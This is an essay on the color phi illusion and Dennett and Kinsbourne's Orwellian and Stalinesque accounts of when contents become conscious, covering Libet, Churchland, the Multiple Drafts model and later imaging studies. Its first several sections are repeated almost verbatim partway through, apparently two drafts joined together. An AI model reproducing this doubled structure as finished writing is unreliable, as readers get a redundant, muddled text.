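# Orwellian and Stalinesque Revision: The Color Phi Illusion and the Timing of Consciousness

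## The color phi illusion and two ways to explain it

The color phi illusion is a visual effect in which two spots of different colors, flashed one after the other in different places, look like one spot that moves and changes color on the way. For example, a red spot appears on the left and goes out, and a moment later a green spot appears on the right. Many viewers see a red spot move to the right and turn green about halfway across, although nothing moved and no colored light appeared between the two places. This is puzzling because viewers seem to see the spot turn green before it reaches the place where the green flash occurs, yet the brain has no information that green is coming until that flash occurs.

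In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne used the color phi illusion as one of four test cases in an argument about when things become conscious. They considered two explanations of the illusion. The brain might edit the scene before the viewer experiences it, or it might rewrite the memory afterward. Dennett and Kinsbourne claimed that no fact settles which explanation is right.

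The illusion is a kind of apparent motion, in which people see one object move when separate still objects appear in quick succession. Film and television depend on this effect, which the psychologist Max Wertheimer studied in 1912 and named "phi". The colored version is less robust than its fame in philosophy might suggest. In *Colour Phi Phenomenon*, an online demonstration with adjustable timing, distance and colors, Bach calls the effect subtle and warns that some people just see two disks, one after the other. Even people who see motion may not see the color change along the way. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because it requires only that some people sincerely report the mid-course change.

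### Goodman's question and the 1976 experiment

The experiment began with a question from Nelson Goodman, a philosopher at Harvard. The psychologist Paul Kolers had been studying what people see when the two flashed figures differ in shape, such as a square followed by a circle. Goodman asked what would happen if they differed in color instead. The motion might break down, leaving two separate flashes, or the moving spot might pass through the colors in between, much as a square can seem to change smoothly into a circle. Goodman described how the experiment came about, and puzzled over its result, in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978).

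Kolers and Michael von Grünau published their answer in 1976, in *Shape and Color in Apparent Motion*. People still saw motion when the two stimuli differed in color. As Chong, Hong and Shim (2014) summarize the finding in *Color updating on the apparent motion path*, the color along the path seemed to switch abruptly from that of the first stimulus to that of the second, with no intermediate color, whether the pair was red and green or blue and yellow. A change of shape, by contrast, looked continuous, so the object seemed to deform as it traveled.

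In the version that became standard in the philosophical literature, each spot stays lit for 150 milliseconds (ms), with a dark gap of 50 ms between them. The green spot therefore comes on 200 ms after the red one. Any explanation of the illusion has to specify what the viewer was conscious of during those 200 ms.

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe observers using a pointer to show roughly where the illusory spot changed color. Kolers and von Grünau actually used a matching task, in which observers compared what they saw with a physical stimulus. The discrepancy doesn't affect the philosophical argument, because under either procedure observers can judge where the color changed only after the green flash has registered. The data therefore consist of judgments about a completed episode, and neither procedure records the experience as it happens.

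The method limits what the experiment can show about color. An observer who reports a clean jump from red to green is describing how the episode seemed, but some part of the visual system may have represented an intermediate color that the observer didn't report. Nearly four decades after the 1976 experiment, Chong and colleagues pointed out limits of its method and considered it still unresolved whether the brain represents intermediate colors along the path.

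Goodman asked how a viewer can fill in the places between the two flashes before the second flash has happened. The color change makes this problem harder to overlook, but it also arises for ordinary apparent motion, because a viewer seems to see a white spot move toward the location of the second flash before that flash occurs.

Anticipation of the second flash can't explain the illusion. Apparent motion occurs even when the second flash may fall on either side of the first at random, and viewers see the spot move toward the side where the flash appears. The brain must therefore construct the motion and the color change after it has registered the second flash. Goodman found this proposal in work from 1930 by van der Waals and Roelofs, who held that the viewer produces the intervening motion retrospectively and projects it backward in time.

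"After the second flash" is ambiguous. The brain might construct the motion before the viewer is conscious of anything in the sequence, or after the viewer has been conscious of two still spots. Dennett and Kinsbourne named these two explanations.

### Orwellian and Stalinesque revision

The contrast between the Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations seems to require a line in the brain that contents cross to become conscious. Dennett calls this line the Cartesian theater, a supposed place or stage in the brain where contents become conscious on arrival, so that the order of arrival is the order of experience. The name alludes to René Descartes, who thought that the brain and an immaterial mind met at a single point. Many people who reject the immaterial mind still tacitly assume such a point.

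An Orwellian revision changes the memory of an experience after the experience has happened. For example, you go to a party on Sunday, and overnight somebody tampers with your brain and inserts a memory of a woman in a hat who was never there. On Monday you recall her at the party, and nothing in your own mind gives you reason to doubt the memory. You clearly did not experience her on Sunday. You first had the vivid experience of seeming to remember her on Monday. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this kind of revision Orwellian after the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which rewrites the archives so that later readers cannot find out what happened.

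A regime can also deceive posterity by staging a show trial. The confessions are scripted and the evidence is fake, but the trial does take place, so a newspaper report of what happened in the courtroom is accurate. Stalin's government did this in the 1930s, hence "Stalinesque". A Stalinesque revision changes content before it is experienced, so the experience itself is false but the person remembers it correctly. An actor at the party, dressed as a guest to fool you, would be similar, except that in the cases that matter here the staging happens inside your own head.

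A historian who has only the newspaper may be unable to tell an accurate report of a rigged trial from a report of a trial that never took place. But the trial either took place or it didn't, and a surviving witness or a photograph could in principle settle the question. The same is true of the party. A whole night passed between the experience and the tampering, so if someone had asked you on Sunday evening whether a woman in a hat was there, you would have said no.

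Dennett and Kinsbourne then shorten the interval. A long-haired woman without glasses jogs past you. About a second later, an old memory of another woman with short hair and glasses contaminates your memory of the jogger, and when someone asks you to describe her, you sincerely report glasses. By analogy with the party, this looks Orwellian, because you briefly saw her as she was before your memory of her was altered.

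But the old memory, already in your head when the jogger came by, could instead have interfered while your visual system was still working out what was in front of you. You would then have hallucinated the glasses from the start and remembered the hallucination faithfully ever since, which would make the case Stalinesque. To most people the two accounts describe plainly different events, since only on the Orwellian account did she look bare-faced to you, however briefly. But the kind of evidence that was available on Sunday evening is missing here. Your testimony is the same on both accounts, and nobody questioned you during the second in which, on the Orwellian account, you would still have given the right answer.

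### Color phi on a timeline

The interval is even shorter in color phi. If the red spot appears at 0 ms and the green spot at 200 ms, and we assume a round figure of 100 ms for the brain to identify a spot's color, then the brain has "red, on the left" at 100 ms and "green, on the right" at 300 ms. These times are the same under both explanations.

On the Stalinesque explanation, the brain holds the red spot back from consciousness, so at 100 ms the viewer is conscious of nothing in the sequence. At 300 ms the brain receives the green spot's color and position and uses both ends of the path to make up the middle, a red spot moving right followed by a green spot moving right. The viewer becomes conscious of the sequence only after this, in the order red, red moving, green moving, green. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the arrangement to a broadcast with a short delay, which gives an editor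 time to insert frames before anything airs. The viewer's report accurately describes what the viewer experienced. The drawback of this explanation is that consciousness of the red spot has to lag at least 200 ms behind the moment when the brain could first have delivered it. The brain would presumably need to impose such a delay all the time, since nothing indicates when the red spot comes on whether a green one will follow.

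The Orwellian explanation involves no delay in consciousness. The viewer is conscious of a stationary red spot at about 100 ms and a stationary green one at about 300 ms, and at this stage experiences no motion or color change. Within a fraction of a second, the brain replaces the memory of two unrelated spots with a more coherent one, in which a single spot moved and changed color. By the time the viewer can answer the question "what did you see?", the original memory is gone. The viewer sincerely reports motion but is wrong about what the experience was. This explanation also has a drawback, because it implies that people have experiences they would flatly deny having had.

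In both explanations, the brain makes up the same content from the same two flashes at roughly the same time, and the viewer gives the same report. The explanations differ over what the viewer was conscious of between roughly 100 and 300 ms.

### Pressing a button

It seems that a response quicker than speech should settle which explanation is right. Experimenters could ask people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot, then compare trials where the red spot appears alone with trials where a green spot follows 200 ms later. If people become conscious of red only after the green spot appears, they should presumably press later on the trials with a green spot.

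Dennett and Kinsbourne predicted that people would press the button at about the same time on both kinds of trial. They reported no experiment, and the prediction rests on what was already known about reaction times. People commonly press a button within about 200 to 250 ms of the onset of a light. Part of that time is needed for signals to travel in from the eye and out to the hand, and part for preparing the movement, so the time left is too short to include a 200 ms delay. On the timeline above, a press at 250 ms comes before the brain has identified the green spot.

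The prediction is a safe one, I think most vision scientists would agree, though an actual experiment would need some care.

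## The color phi illusion and two ways to explain it

In the color phi illusion, two spots of different colors, flashed one after the other in different places, look like one spot that moves and changes color on the way. For example, a red spot flashes on the left, and a moment later a green spot flashes on the right. Many viewers see a red spot move right and turn green about halfway across, although nothing moved and no colored light appeared in between. The timing is puzzling because viewers seem to see the spot turn green before it reaches the place of the green flash, yet the brain could have no information that green is coming until that flash occurs.

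In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne used color phi as one of four test cases in an argument about when things become conscious. They set out two explanations of the illusion. The brain might edit the scene before the viewer experiences it, or it might rewrite the viewer's memory afterward. They claimed that no fact settles which explanation is right.

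The illusion is a form of apparent motion, in which people see one object move when separate still objects appear in quick succession. Film and television depend on this effect. The psychologist Max Wertheimer studied it in 1912 and named it "phi". The colored version is less robust than its fame in philosophy might suggest. In *Colour Phi Phenomenon*, an online demonstration with adjustable timing, distance and colors, Bach calls the effect subtle and warns that some people just see two disks, one after the other. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since it requires only that some people sincerely report the mid-course change.

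### Goodman's question and the 1976 experiment

The psychologist Paul Kolers had been studying what people see when the two flashed figures differ in shape, such as a square followed by a circle. Nelson Goodman, a philosopher at Harvard, prompted the color experiment by asking what would happen if the figures differed in color instead. The apparent motion might break down, leaving two separate flashes, or the moving spot might pass through the colors in between, much as a square can seem to turn gradually into a circle. Goodman discussed the result in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978).

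Kolers and Michael von Grünau published their answer in 1976, in *Shape and Color in Apparent Motion*. Observers still saw motion when the two stimuli differed in color. According to *Color updating on the apparent motion path* (Chong, Hong and Shim, 2014), with red and green, or with blue and yellow, the color along the path seemed to switch abruptly from that of the first stimulus to that of the second, with no intermediate color. A change of shape, however, looked continuous, so the object seemed to deform as it traveled.

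In the version that became standard in the philosophical literature, each spot stays lit for 150 milliseconds (ms), with a dark gap of 50 ms between them. The green spot therefore comes on 200 ms after the red one does, and any explanation of the illusion must account for what the viewer was conscious of during that interval.

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe observers using a pointer to show where the illusory spot changed color, but Kolers and von Grünau used a matching task, in which observers compared what they saw with a physical stimulus. The discrepancy doesn't affect the philosophical argument, because under either procedure observers can judge where the color changed only after the green flash has registered. The data are therefore judgments about a completed episode, not records of the experience as it happened.

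The method limits what the experiment can establish about color. An observer who reports a clean jump from red to green is describing how the episode seemed, and some part of the visual system may still have passed through an intermediate color that never reached the report. Nearly four decades later, Chong and colleagues pointed out limits of the 1976 method and considered it still inconclusive whether the brain represents intermediate colors along the path. If it does, "the spot jumps from red to green" accurately describes what people report but not all of the underlying processing.

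Either way, the main puzzle is Goodman's question of how a viewer can fill in the places between the two flashes before the second one happens. The color change makes this puzzle easier to notice, but it also arises in ordinary apparent motion, where a viewer seems to see a white spot start moving right before the second flash has shown where it will go.

The brain must construct the motion and the color change after it has registered the second flash. Viewers who have watched the same red-green pair many times may anticipate the second flash, but anticipation can't explain the illusion. Apparent motion also occurs when the second flash falls at random on either side of the first, and viewers see the spot move toward the side where the flash appears. Goodman found this idea of later construction in 1930 work by van der Waals and Roelofs, who held that the intervening motion is produced retrospectively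 and projected backward in time.

After the second flash, the brain might construct the motion before the viewer is conscious of anything in the sequence, or after the viewer has already been conscious of two still spots.

### Orwellian and Stalinesque revision

The contrast between Orwellian and Stalinesque revision seems to need a line in the brain that contents cross to become conscious. Dennett calls this picture the Cartesian theater, a supposed place or stage in the brain where contents become conscious on arrival, so that the order of arrival is the order of experience. The name alludes to René Descartes, who thought the brain and an immaterial mind met at a single point. Many people who reject the immaterial mind still tacitly assume such a point in the brain.

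Dennett and Kinsbourne call a revision Orwellian when it changes the memory of an experience after the experience has happened. The name comes from the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose staff rewrite the archives so that later readers cannot find out what happened. In a clear case, you go to a party on Sunday, and overnight somebody tampers with your brain and inserts a memory of a woman in a hat who was never there. On Monday you remember seeing her at the party and can find no reason to doubt it. You clearly did not experience her on Sunday, but on Monday you had, for the first time, a vivid experience of seeming to remember her.

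A regime can also deceive posterity by staging a show trial, as Stalin's government did in the 1930s. The confessions are scripted and the evidence is fake, but the trial does take place, and a newspaper account of it can be accurate. Similarly, a Stalinesque revision changes a content before the person experiences it, so the experience itself is false and the person remembers it correctly.

A historian who has only the newspaper may be unable to tell a faithful report of a rigged trial from an invented report of a trial that never took place. There is still a fact about whether the trial took place, and a surviving witness or photograph could in principle settle it. The same is true of the party. A whole night separates the experience from the tampering, so if someone had asked you on Sunday evening about a woman in a hat, you would have said there was no such person.

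Dennett and Kinsbourne then shorten the interval. A long-haired woman without glasses jogs past you. About a second later, an old memory of another woman, who wore glasses, contaminates your memory of the jogger. When asked to describe her, you sincerely say she wore glasses. By analogy with the party, this looks Orwellian, because you briefly saw her as she was before your memory changed.

Alternatively, the old memory, already in your head when the jogger came by, could have interfered while your visual system was still working out what was in front of you. You would then have hallucinated the glasses from the start and remembered the hallucination faithfully ever since, which would make the case Stalinesque. To most people the two stories describe plainly different events, because only on the Orwellian story did she ever look to you, however briefly, like a woman without glasses. But the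 evidence that was available on Sunday evening is missing here. Your testimony is the same on both stories, and nobody questioned you during the one second when, on the Orwellian story, you would still have given the right answer.

### Color phi on a timeline

In color phi the interval is even shorter. If the red spot appears at 0 ms and the green spot at 200 ms, and the brain takes 100 ms to identify a spot's color (a round figure chosen for illustration), then it identifies "red, on the left" at 100 ms and "green, on the right" at 300 ms. Both explanations are compatible with these times.

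On the Stalinesque explanation, the viewer is not conscious of any of the sequence at 100 ms. At 300 ms the brain receives the green spot's color and position and fills in the path between the two spots, with a red spot moving right followed by a green spot moving right. The viewer only then becomes conscious of the sequence, in the order red, red moving, green moving, green. This is like a "live" broadcast with a short delay, which lets an editor insert frames before anything airs. The viewer's report accurately describes what the viewer experienced. The drawback of this explanation is that consciousness of the red spot has to lag some 200 ms behind the moment when it could first have occurred, presumably every time, since nothing about a red spot indicates whether a green one will follow.

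The Orwellian explanation involves no such delay. The viewer is conscious of a stationary red spot at about 100 ms and a stationary green one at about 300 ms, and experiences no motion or color change at this stage. Within a fraction of a second, the brain replaces the record of two separate spots with a more coherent one, in which a single spot moved and changed color. By the time the viewer can say what they saw, the original record is gone. The viewer sincerely reports motion but is wrong about what the experience had been. This explanation also has a drawback, because it implies that people have experiences they would deny having had.

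In both explanations, the brain invents the same content from the same two flashes, and the viewer gives the same report. The explanations differ over what the viewer was conscious of in the few hundred milliseconds before the report.

### Pressing a button

It seems that a response quicker than a description should settle this. Experimenters could ask people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot, and compare trials in which the red spot appears alone with trials in which a green spot follows 200 ms later. If people become conscious of red early, they should press early too.

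Dennett and Kinsbourne predicted that the press would come at about the same time on both kinds of trial, and too early to have waited for the green spot. They based this on what was already known about reaction times and did not report an experiment. People commonly press a button within about 200 to 250 ms of the onset of a light. That interval includes the time signals take to travel from the eye and to the hand, and the time needed to prepare the movement, so it leaves too little time for a 200 ms delay. A press at 250 ms on the timeline above comes before the brain has identified the green spot.

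In an actual experiment, someone who knows that every trial starts with red can press at the first flicker of light, without waiting to see its color. Mixing in trials that start with other colors would prevent this, but it would also slow the presses and reduce the margin. Suppose the prediction holds anyway.

The viewer was told to press a button on experiencing red, and pressed it before the green spot appeared. An Orwellian theorist will conclude that the viewer must have been conscious of a red spot that was not yet moving. If the viewer insists that the spot was moving from the start, the theorist will attribute this to a false memory.

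A Stalinesque theorist can accept that the press happened at the same millisecond. On this account, the viewer responded to the red spot before becoming conscious of it. The instruction had set up a connection between detecting red and moving the finger, and this connection triggered the press while the sequence was still being edited. The viewer remembers the experience accurately and is mistaken only in thinking that the conscious sight of red came first and caused the press.

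The Orwellian explanation implies that the viewer is wrong about the earlier experience, and the Stalinesque explanation implies that the viewer is wrong about what caused the button press. We can't tell from the timing of the press which error the viewer made, because supporters of the two explanations disagree about whether pressing a button on instruction is a sign of consciousness.

### Libet and Churchland

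The same difficulty had already come up in a real dispute. Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist in San Francisco, worked with neurosurgical patients who were awake with part of the brain's surface exposed. When Libet stimulated the area that handles touch with weak electrical pulses, patients reported a sensation only if the pulses continued long enough, up to about 500 ms. Libet concluded from this and related results that an ordinary touch on the skin also takes up to about 500 ms of brain activity to become conscious, although the person believes they felt it immediately.

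If Libet was right that consciousness lags a stimulus by about half a second, there is enough time for Stalinesque revision, since the two flashes in color phi are much closer together than that. The delay that seemed excessive would then be a normal part of how consciousness works.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland doubted it, and described a simple test in *On the Alleged Backwards Referral of Experiences* (1981). She asked nine subjects to say "go" as soon as they felt a stimulus on the skin like those Libet had used. They said it after 358 ms on average. Because saying a word takes time, Churchland inferred that they must have been conscious of the touch by about 200 ms, well short of Libet's figure.

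Libet replied in the same journal that the response began unconsciously. People can detect a stimulus and react to it purposefully before they are aware of it, and in Libet's view saying a word is no better evidence of awareness than pressing a button. The subjects did become conscious of the touch, but only after they had begun the response of saying "go". This is the Stalinesque theorist's answer to the button test, applied to real experimental data.

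The reply has some merit, because people do react to things before they can have thought about them, as when a driver brakes for a child. In *Mind Time* (2004) Libet also appealed to an experiment by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, whose subjects normally reacted within 200 to 300 ms. When Jensen asked them to slow down by about 100 ms, they couldn't do it, and their reaction times jumped to 600 ms or more. Libet took this to mean that nobody can deliberately slow a response without first being aware of the stimulus, which takes half a second. The results also fit a more ordinary explanation, that deliberately measuring out a tenth of a second is harder than reacting, and harder tasks take longer.

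Libet could not rule out the Orwellian alternative by asking the subjects, either. In 1965 he had allowed that there might be a fleeting awareness that leaves no memory. If such awareness exists, Churchland's subjects could have felt the touch at 200 ms, forgotten it completely, and described only what they remembered from half a second onward.

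## The Multiple Drafts model and the argument that there is no fact

Libet and Churchland disagreed about when a touch becomes conscious, but both assumed that it does so at a particular moment. Dennett and Kinsbourne reject this assumption and think the Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations of color phi both depend on it. Their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, describes perception without any such moment.

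### No finish line in the brain

The assumption is hard to give up because it works well outside the head. Dennett (1992), in *Temporal anomalies of consciousness*, uses the example of distant fireworks. You see the burst before you hear it because light reaches you sooner than sound. At that scale we can treat an observer as a point, and the observer experiences signals in the order they reach that point.

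It is harder to say which of two signals came first inside the brain, partly because the brain takes longer to process sights than sounds. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel found that people press a button 30 to 40 ms later in response to a light than to a sound. Sound takes about that long to travel 10 meters, so people should respond equally quickly to a light and a sound produced together 10 meters away. But Pöppel timed the button press, which happens outside the brain. Inside the brain, the light signal might reach one area before the sound signal and another area after it, so the question of which came first has no answer unless we specify an area.

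The eye is clearly on the input side and the hand is clearly on the output side, but it doesn't follow that a border runs between them. The argument for a midpoint is that signals traced inward from the eye and backward from the hand have to meet somewhere. Dennett compares this with the economist Arthur Laffer's argument about taxes. Tax rates of 0% and 100% both raise nothing, so it seems that revenue must climb smoothly to a single peak in between. But the two ends tell you very little about the middle, where the curve could have several peaks.

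### How the model works

On the Multiple Drafts model, specialized processes in different parts of the brain each settle some feature, such as a color, a position or a direction of motion, and they finish at different times. The brain settles each feature at a particular place and time, which a neuroscientist could in principle measure, but that time is not when the person becomes conscious of the feature. Many features settled this way never become part of anything the person would call an experience.

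Once a process has identified the spot as red, no later process has to do so again. The result can already guide a movement, influence other processes or leave a trace in memory. In a Cartesian theater, all this processing would only prepare the color for display to an inner audience, which would then have to recognize it as red.

*Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992), a reply to critics, adds that these small judgments affect one another. Judgments that conflict with the rest tend to drop out, which keeps the overall account fairly coherent without anyone in charge. At any moment the brain holds several partial accounts of what just happened, all open to revision. Similarly, a research paper that circulates by email may have no date of publication, because colleagues quote from different versions while the author keeps changing it.

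What a person reports depends on when and how somebody asks. A probe is a question, task or signal that draws a response at a particular moment. An early probe may reveal how soon the brain made some discrimination, but it can also disrupt what would have happened next. If the probe comes the next morning, the person may have a tidied-up story or none at all. On this model, no probe can be timed to catch the real stream of consciousness, because no single draft counts as the real one.

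In a commentary on the original paper, the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod described a result that fits the Multiple Drafts model. People responded to a change in a stimulus sooner by hand than by voice. Jeannerod took the hand response to be preconscious and the spoken response to reflect experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne doubt this, because redirecting a hand that is already moving takes little reprogramming, while the link between the stimulus and a spoken response is arbitrary. That difference could be enough to make the voice slower. They think that different drafts directed the two responses, and that there is no fact about whether awareness came before or after the spoken one.

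In color phi, one process settles the color and place of the red spot, and that result can already trigger a button press. Another process later does the same for the green spot. Motion-sensitive processes then produce the judgment that one spot moved across and changed color on the way. A viewer who is asked what happened answers from this last judgment. The model includes no extra step in which the sequence is presented to the viewer, so the revision cannot come before or after such a step.

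The cutaneous rabbit is a similar effect in touch. A rapid series of taps at a few separate places on the arm feels like evenly spaced hops along it. A tap at the wrist can feel displaced toward the elbow even though the elbow has not yet been tapped when the wrist tap occurs, so we can ask whether the person first felt it at the wrist and then forgot.

### Time represented and time of representing

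Goodman asked how the brain can fill in the path before the second flash. Dennett and Kinsbourne answer by distinguishing the time represented, when an event is taken to have happened, from the time of representing, when the brain state with that content occurs.

They illustrate the difference with the end of the War of 1812. British and American negotiators signed a truce in Belgium on December 24, 1814, but the news traveled slowly, and the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans in January. Suppose a British commander in Calcutta hears about the battle first and about the truce days later. The letters carry dates, so the commander can work out that the truce came first, even though news of it arrived second.

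The brain could likewise determine that the color changed only after the green flash, yet represent the change as happening earlier, without anything traveling back in time. We already accept that the brain can represent a shape without reproducing it. When you look at a large ring, the activity it causes in the visual cortex forms two half-circles back to back, and no later stage has to join them for you to see a ring.

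The time of representing and the time represented do usually correspond, since a brain that has to act can't wait long for late information, and some tasks may require the order of representing to match the order represented. *The Cartesian Theater Stance* (Glymour, Grush and colleagues, 1992) makes the stronger claim that a person experiences the content of a sequence of experiences in the order in which the experiences occur, or does not experience that sequence at all. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply with an imaginary dream in which the brain composes the final scene first and the opening scene last. The dreamer need not notice anything odd, provided that each scene has the right place in the story. The example helps make sense of how the two orders could differ, but it isn't evidence that brains ever compose dreams this way.

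Separating the two times removes the appearance of precognition, but Orwellian and Stalinesque theorists can both accept the separation. Showing that neither side is right requires a further argument.

### The argument

In their reply, Dennett and Kinsbourne give a shorter version of their argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations differ only in whether the revision comes before or after the onset of consciousness for the content in question.
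2. That difference is real only if the onset can be dated at least as finely as the revisions.
3. Nothing dates the onset that finely, except by arbitrary choice.
4. So at this scale there is no fact about which explanation is right.

The first premise seems hard to dispute, because the two theorists agree about the brain events and the viewer's report. They can also agree that the viewer couldn't tell by introspection whether the revision was Orwellian or Stalinesque.

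The second premise is harder to assess because "can be dated" has two meanings. If it means that somebody could find out the date, the premise is doubtful, since plenty of events have dates that nobody will ever know. If it means that the onset has a date that precise, whether or not anyone can discover it, the premise is close to obvious, but the third becomes much harder to defend. Dennett and Kinsbourne then have to show that the onset has no such date, not just that button presses and reports fail to reveal it.

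The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published the debate, had already raised this kind of objection in 1989. We can learn from introspection only when an event seemed to happen, and we have no independent way to check whether it really happened then. Harnad saw this as a limit on measurement that leaves open whether the event had a real time. The show trial analogy supports him, since the trial either took place or didn't, even if no trace of it remains.

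In his editorial commentary on the 1992 paper, Harnad proposed a simple test case, a sudden thought of a pink elephant, now. He argued that there is no outside event to misperceive, so surely we can at least ask when the "now" was experienced. Dennett and Kinsbourne answer that even this thought has parts. The brain has to produce "pink" and "elephant", perhaps at slightly different times, and combine them, which leaves open whether "pink" became conscious before or after the combining. The "now" doesn't help either. They compare it to a postcard that reads "Please visit me NOW", which you mail some time after writing it and which then sits on a friend's desk for weeks. You can't tell which "now" the thought refers to unless you already know when it became conscious. This is a good answer to the idea that simple thoughts have obvious onsets, but Harnad could accept all of it and still maintain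 that the onset exists and we can't find it.

### The verificationism charge

Several other commentators thought that Dennett and Kinsbourne had inferred "there is no fact" from "nobody can tell". The philosophers William Lycan and Robert Van Gulick, along with Glymour and colleagues, called this verificationism, the doctrine that a claim nobody could test is meaningless. Few philosophers now accept that doctrine in general, so the charge would be serious if correct.

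In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett wrote that the Multiple Drafts model makes "writing it down" in memory the criterion for consciousness, and he called his position first-person operationalism. If we apply that criterion strictly, a glimpse of a stationary red spot that left no trace was never conscious. The Orwellian explanation would then be false, leaving the Stalinesque one. Dennett could reply that the button press is a trace of sorts, but that returns us to the dispute over whether a button press is a sign of consciousness.

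Dennett and Kinsbourne give a different argument in their reply to the commentators. They insist that they are realists about experience, and that conscious experiences are real events in the brain, which we can time and locate as precisely as events of that kind allow. They also consider themselves realists about the British Empire, and they ask exactly when it learned of the truce. The best available answer is some time between December 24, 1814 and the middle of January. We could list when each official heard the news, but none of those times was the time the Empire learned of it, because the Empire was nothing more than its people and institutions. They think the same is true of a person and the processes in that person's brain.

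This largely answers the charge of verificationism. Even if a historian had every letter from that winter and knew the minute at which each official read the news, no further document could settle the question about the Empire. A single surviving photograph, by contrast, could settle the question about the show trial. So a question can lack an answer for reasons other than missing evidence, and a person can say so without being a verificationist or denying that the Empire existed.

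The example doesn't show that consciousness is like the Empire. Nearly everyone would agree that for the Empire to be informed was just for various officials to be informed, but critics dispute that being conscious of red is just a matter of various brain processes doing their jobs. Some of them expect that a complete record of the brain would reveal a marker property that has a sharp onset and distinguishes conscious brain events from unconscious ones. *A Defence of Cartesian Materialism* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) even defends the view that Dennett set out to refute, that conscious experience is a process of presentation carried out in the physical material of the brain.

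Susan Hurley, a philosopher who supported the 1992 paper, thought that the charge of verificationism assumes what it needs to prove. The critics assume that an experience is already complete at one instant, and they object that Dennett and Kinsbourne make its reality depend on what the same person can tell an instant later. But if experience isn't made of separate instants, there was no complete earlier experience for the objection to be about. This reply seems right but limited, because it gives the critics no reason to give up the idea that experience is made of instants.

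There is a similar dispute about Dennett's method more generally. According to Williams and Barwich's *Science as Intuition Pump* (2025), Dennett argued against qualia, the supposed private felt qualities of experience, with cases in which rival theories fit the same introspective reports. He counted the tie in favor of his own view, which opponents found shallow or circular. Williams and Barwich reply that these opponents wrongly expect a philosopher to judge each puzzle apart from everything else we have reason to believe. In color phi, how you interpret the tie depends largely on whether you already believe that experience consists entirely of distributed brain processes. If you do, it looks like a sign that there is nothing left to know, but otherwise it looks like we just don't know which theory is right.

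Even if consciousness is like the Empire, the length of the blurred period matters. The Empire definitely hadn't heard about the truce before anyone signed it, and it definitely had by the following summer. Likewise, revising a memory overnight is clearly Orwellian. The question of whether color phi is Orwellian or Stalinesque has no answer only if the onset of consciousness is blurred over something like the 200 ms between the two flashes. Dennett and Kinsbourne speak of a smear of up to several hundred milliseconds, which would be enough. If the smear were only 20 ms, the question would probably have an answer, and the argument would apply only to faster effects.

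### Does the brain fill in the path?

The model also led Dennett and Kinsbourne to a claim that experiments can test more directly. If there is no inner audience, the brain does not need to produce the intermediate frames of the red spot moving and the green spot moving, which Dennett joked in *Consciousness Explained* would be a waste of paint. It can conclude that the spot moved and changed color without them.

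The psychologist Roger Shepard thought this went too far. In his work on illusory motion, people see a bar in one orientation and then another, and it seems to rotate between them. Experimenters can flash a spot along the illusory path and ask whether the bar had already passed it. Shepard argued that the brain does run through intermediate states corresponding to the positions a real rotating bar would occupy. Adina Roskies and C. C. Wood made the same point with other examples of neural filling in. They also proposed a mechanism for apparent motion. The first flash might prime the area around it in every direction, and a similar flash in that area might then set off a motion signal if it arrives before the priming fades.

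Dennett and Kinsbourne conceded that their paper had overstated its case by letting readers infer that the brain never does anything like filling in. On their account, the brain might first judge that the bar turned clockwise at a certain speed, represent that judgment with a roughly continuous process, and then use the process to judge where the bar was when the spot flashed. But they still held, more importantly, that the intermediate states would be working material for further judgments and that nobody would have to watch them. In their words, a motion signal "is not to be confused with a motion picture". The concession barely weakens the no-fact argument, which never depended on whether the brain computes the middle of the path.

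Later brain-imaging studies give Shepard, and Roskies and Wood, some support. In *Primary Visual Cortex Activity along the Apparent-Motion Trace Reflects Illusory Perception*, Muckli, Kohler and colleagues (2005) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to study the primary visual cortex, or V1, in people watching apparent motion. V1 is an early visual area laid out as a map of what the eyes see. They found activity in the parts of the map that represent the space between the two flashes, where no stimulus had appeared. The activity persisted when a demanding task drew people's attention elsewhere. They also used a display that people can see as moving in either of two ways without any change in the display itself, and the results tied the activity to the motion people perceived. *Now You Don't See It, Now You Do* (2005), a summary published in the same journal, suggests that higher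 visual areas probably create the illusion and that V1 helps to sustain it.

Studies using other methods have found less. In *Neural responses to apparent motion can be predicted by responses to non-moving stimuli*, Poncet and Ales (2020) recorded electrical activity from the scalp and tried to predict the response to apparent motion from responses to the same stimuli when nobody saw motion. When the stimuli were far apart, they found no sign of extra interaction between the responses to them. This doesn't contradict the fMRI result, because scalp recordings could easily miss a weak local signal in V1, but it suggests that any effect along a long path is modest.

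*Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* reports an attempt to decode the direction of motion from the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Decoding was nearly perfect for real motion, with V1 contributing most. For illusory motion it was only slightly above chance, and a motion-sensitive area called hMT+ contributed as much as V1. If V1 represented the illusory path as fully as a real one, decoding should probably have worked better.

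None of these studies can show whether the Orwellian or the Stalinesque explanation is correct. The fMRI signal changes over seconds, too slowly to show the order of events within 200 ms, and Muckli and colleagues flashed a white square, so their scans don't show what happens to color along the path. More precise timing wouldn't help much. If a future scanner showed activity halfway along the path at exactly 320 ms, the two theorists would still disagree about whether the viewer had already been conscious of the two spots by then.

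## Could anything mark the moment a content becomes conscious?

A scan showing activity halfway along the illusory path at 320 ms would help us choose between the two explanations if we knew which brain activity makes a content conscious and when that activity starts. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that some marker property must distinguish conscious brain events from unconscious ones. If that property had a sharp onset, we could check whether the representation of a stationary red spot acquired it before the brain constructed the motion. The Orwellian explanation would be right if it did, and the Stalinesque explanation would be right if only the edited sequence ever acquired the property.

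Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest, based on Kinsbourne's earlier work, that a content becomes conscious when it joins the activity that temporarily dominates the cerebral cortex. But this criterion sets no threshold for how long the content must stay. If the stationary red spot joins the dominant activity for 80 ms and then drops out, whether it was conscious depends on whether 80 ms is long enough, and they see no principled way to decide that.

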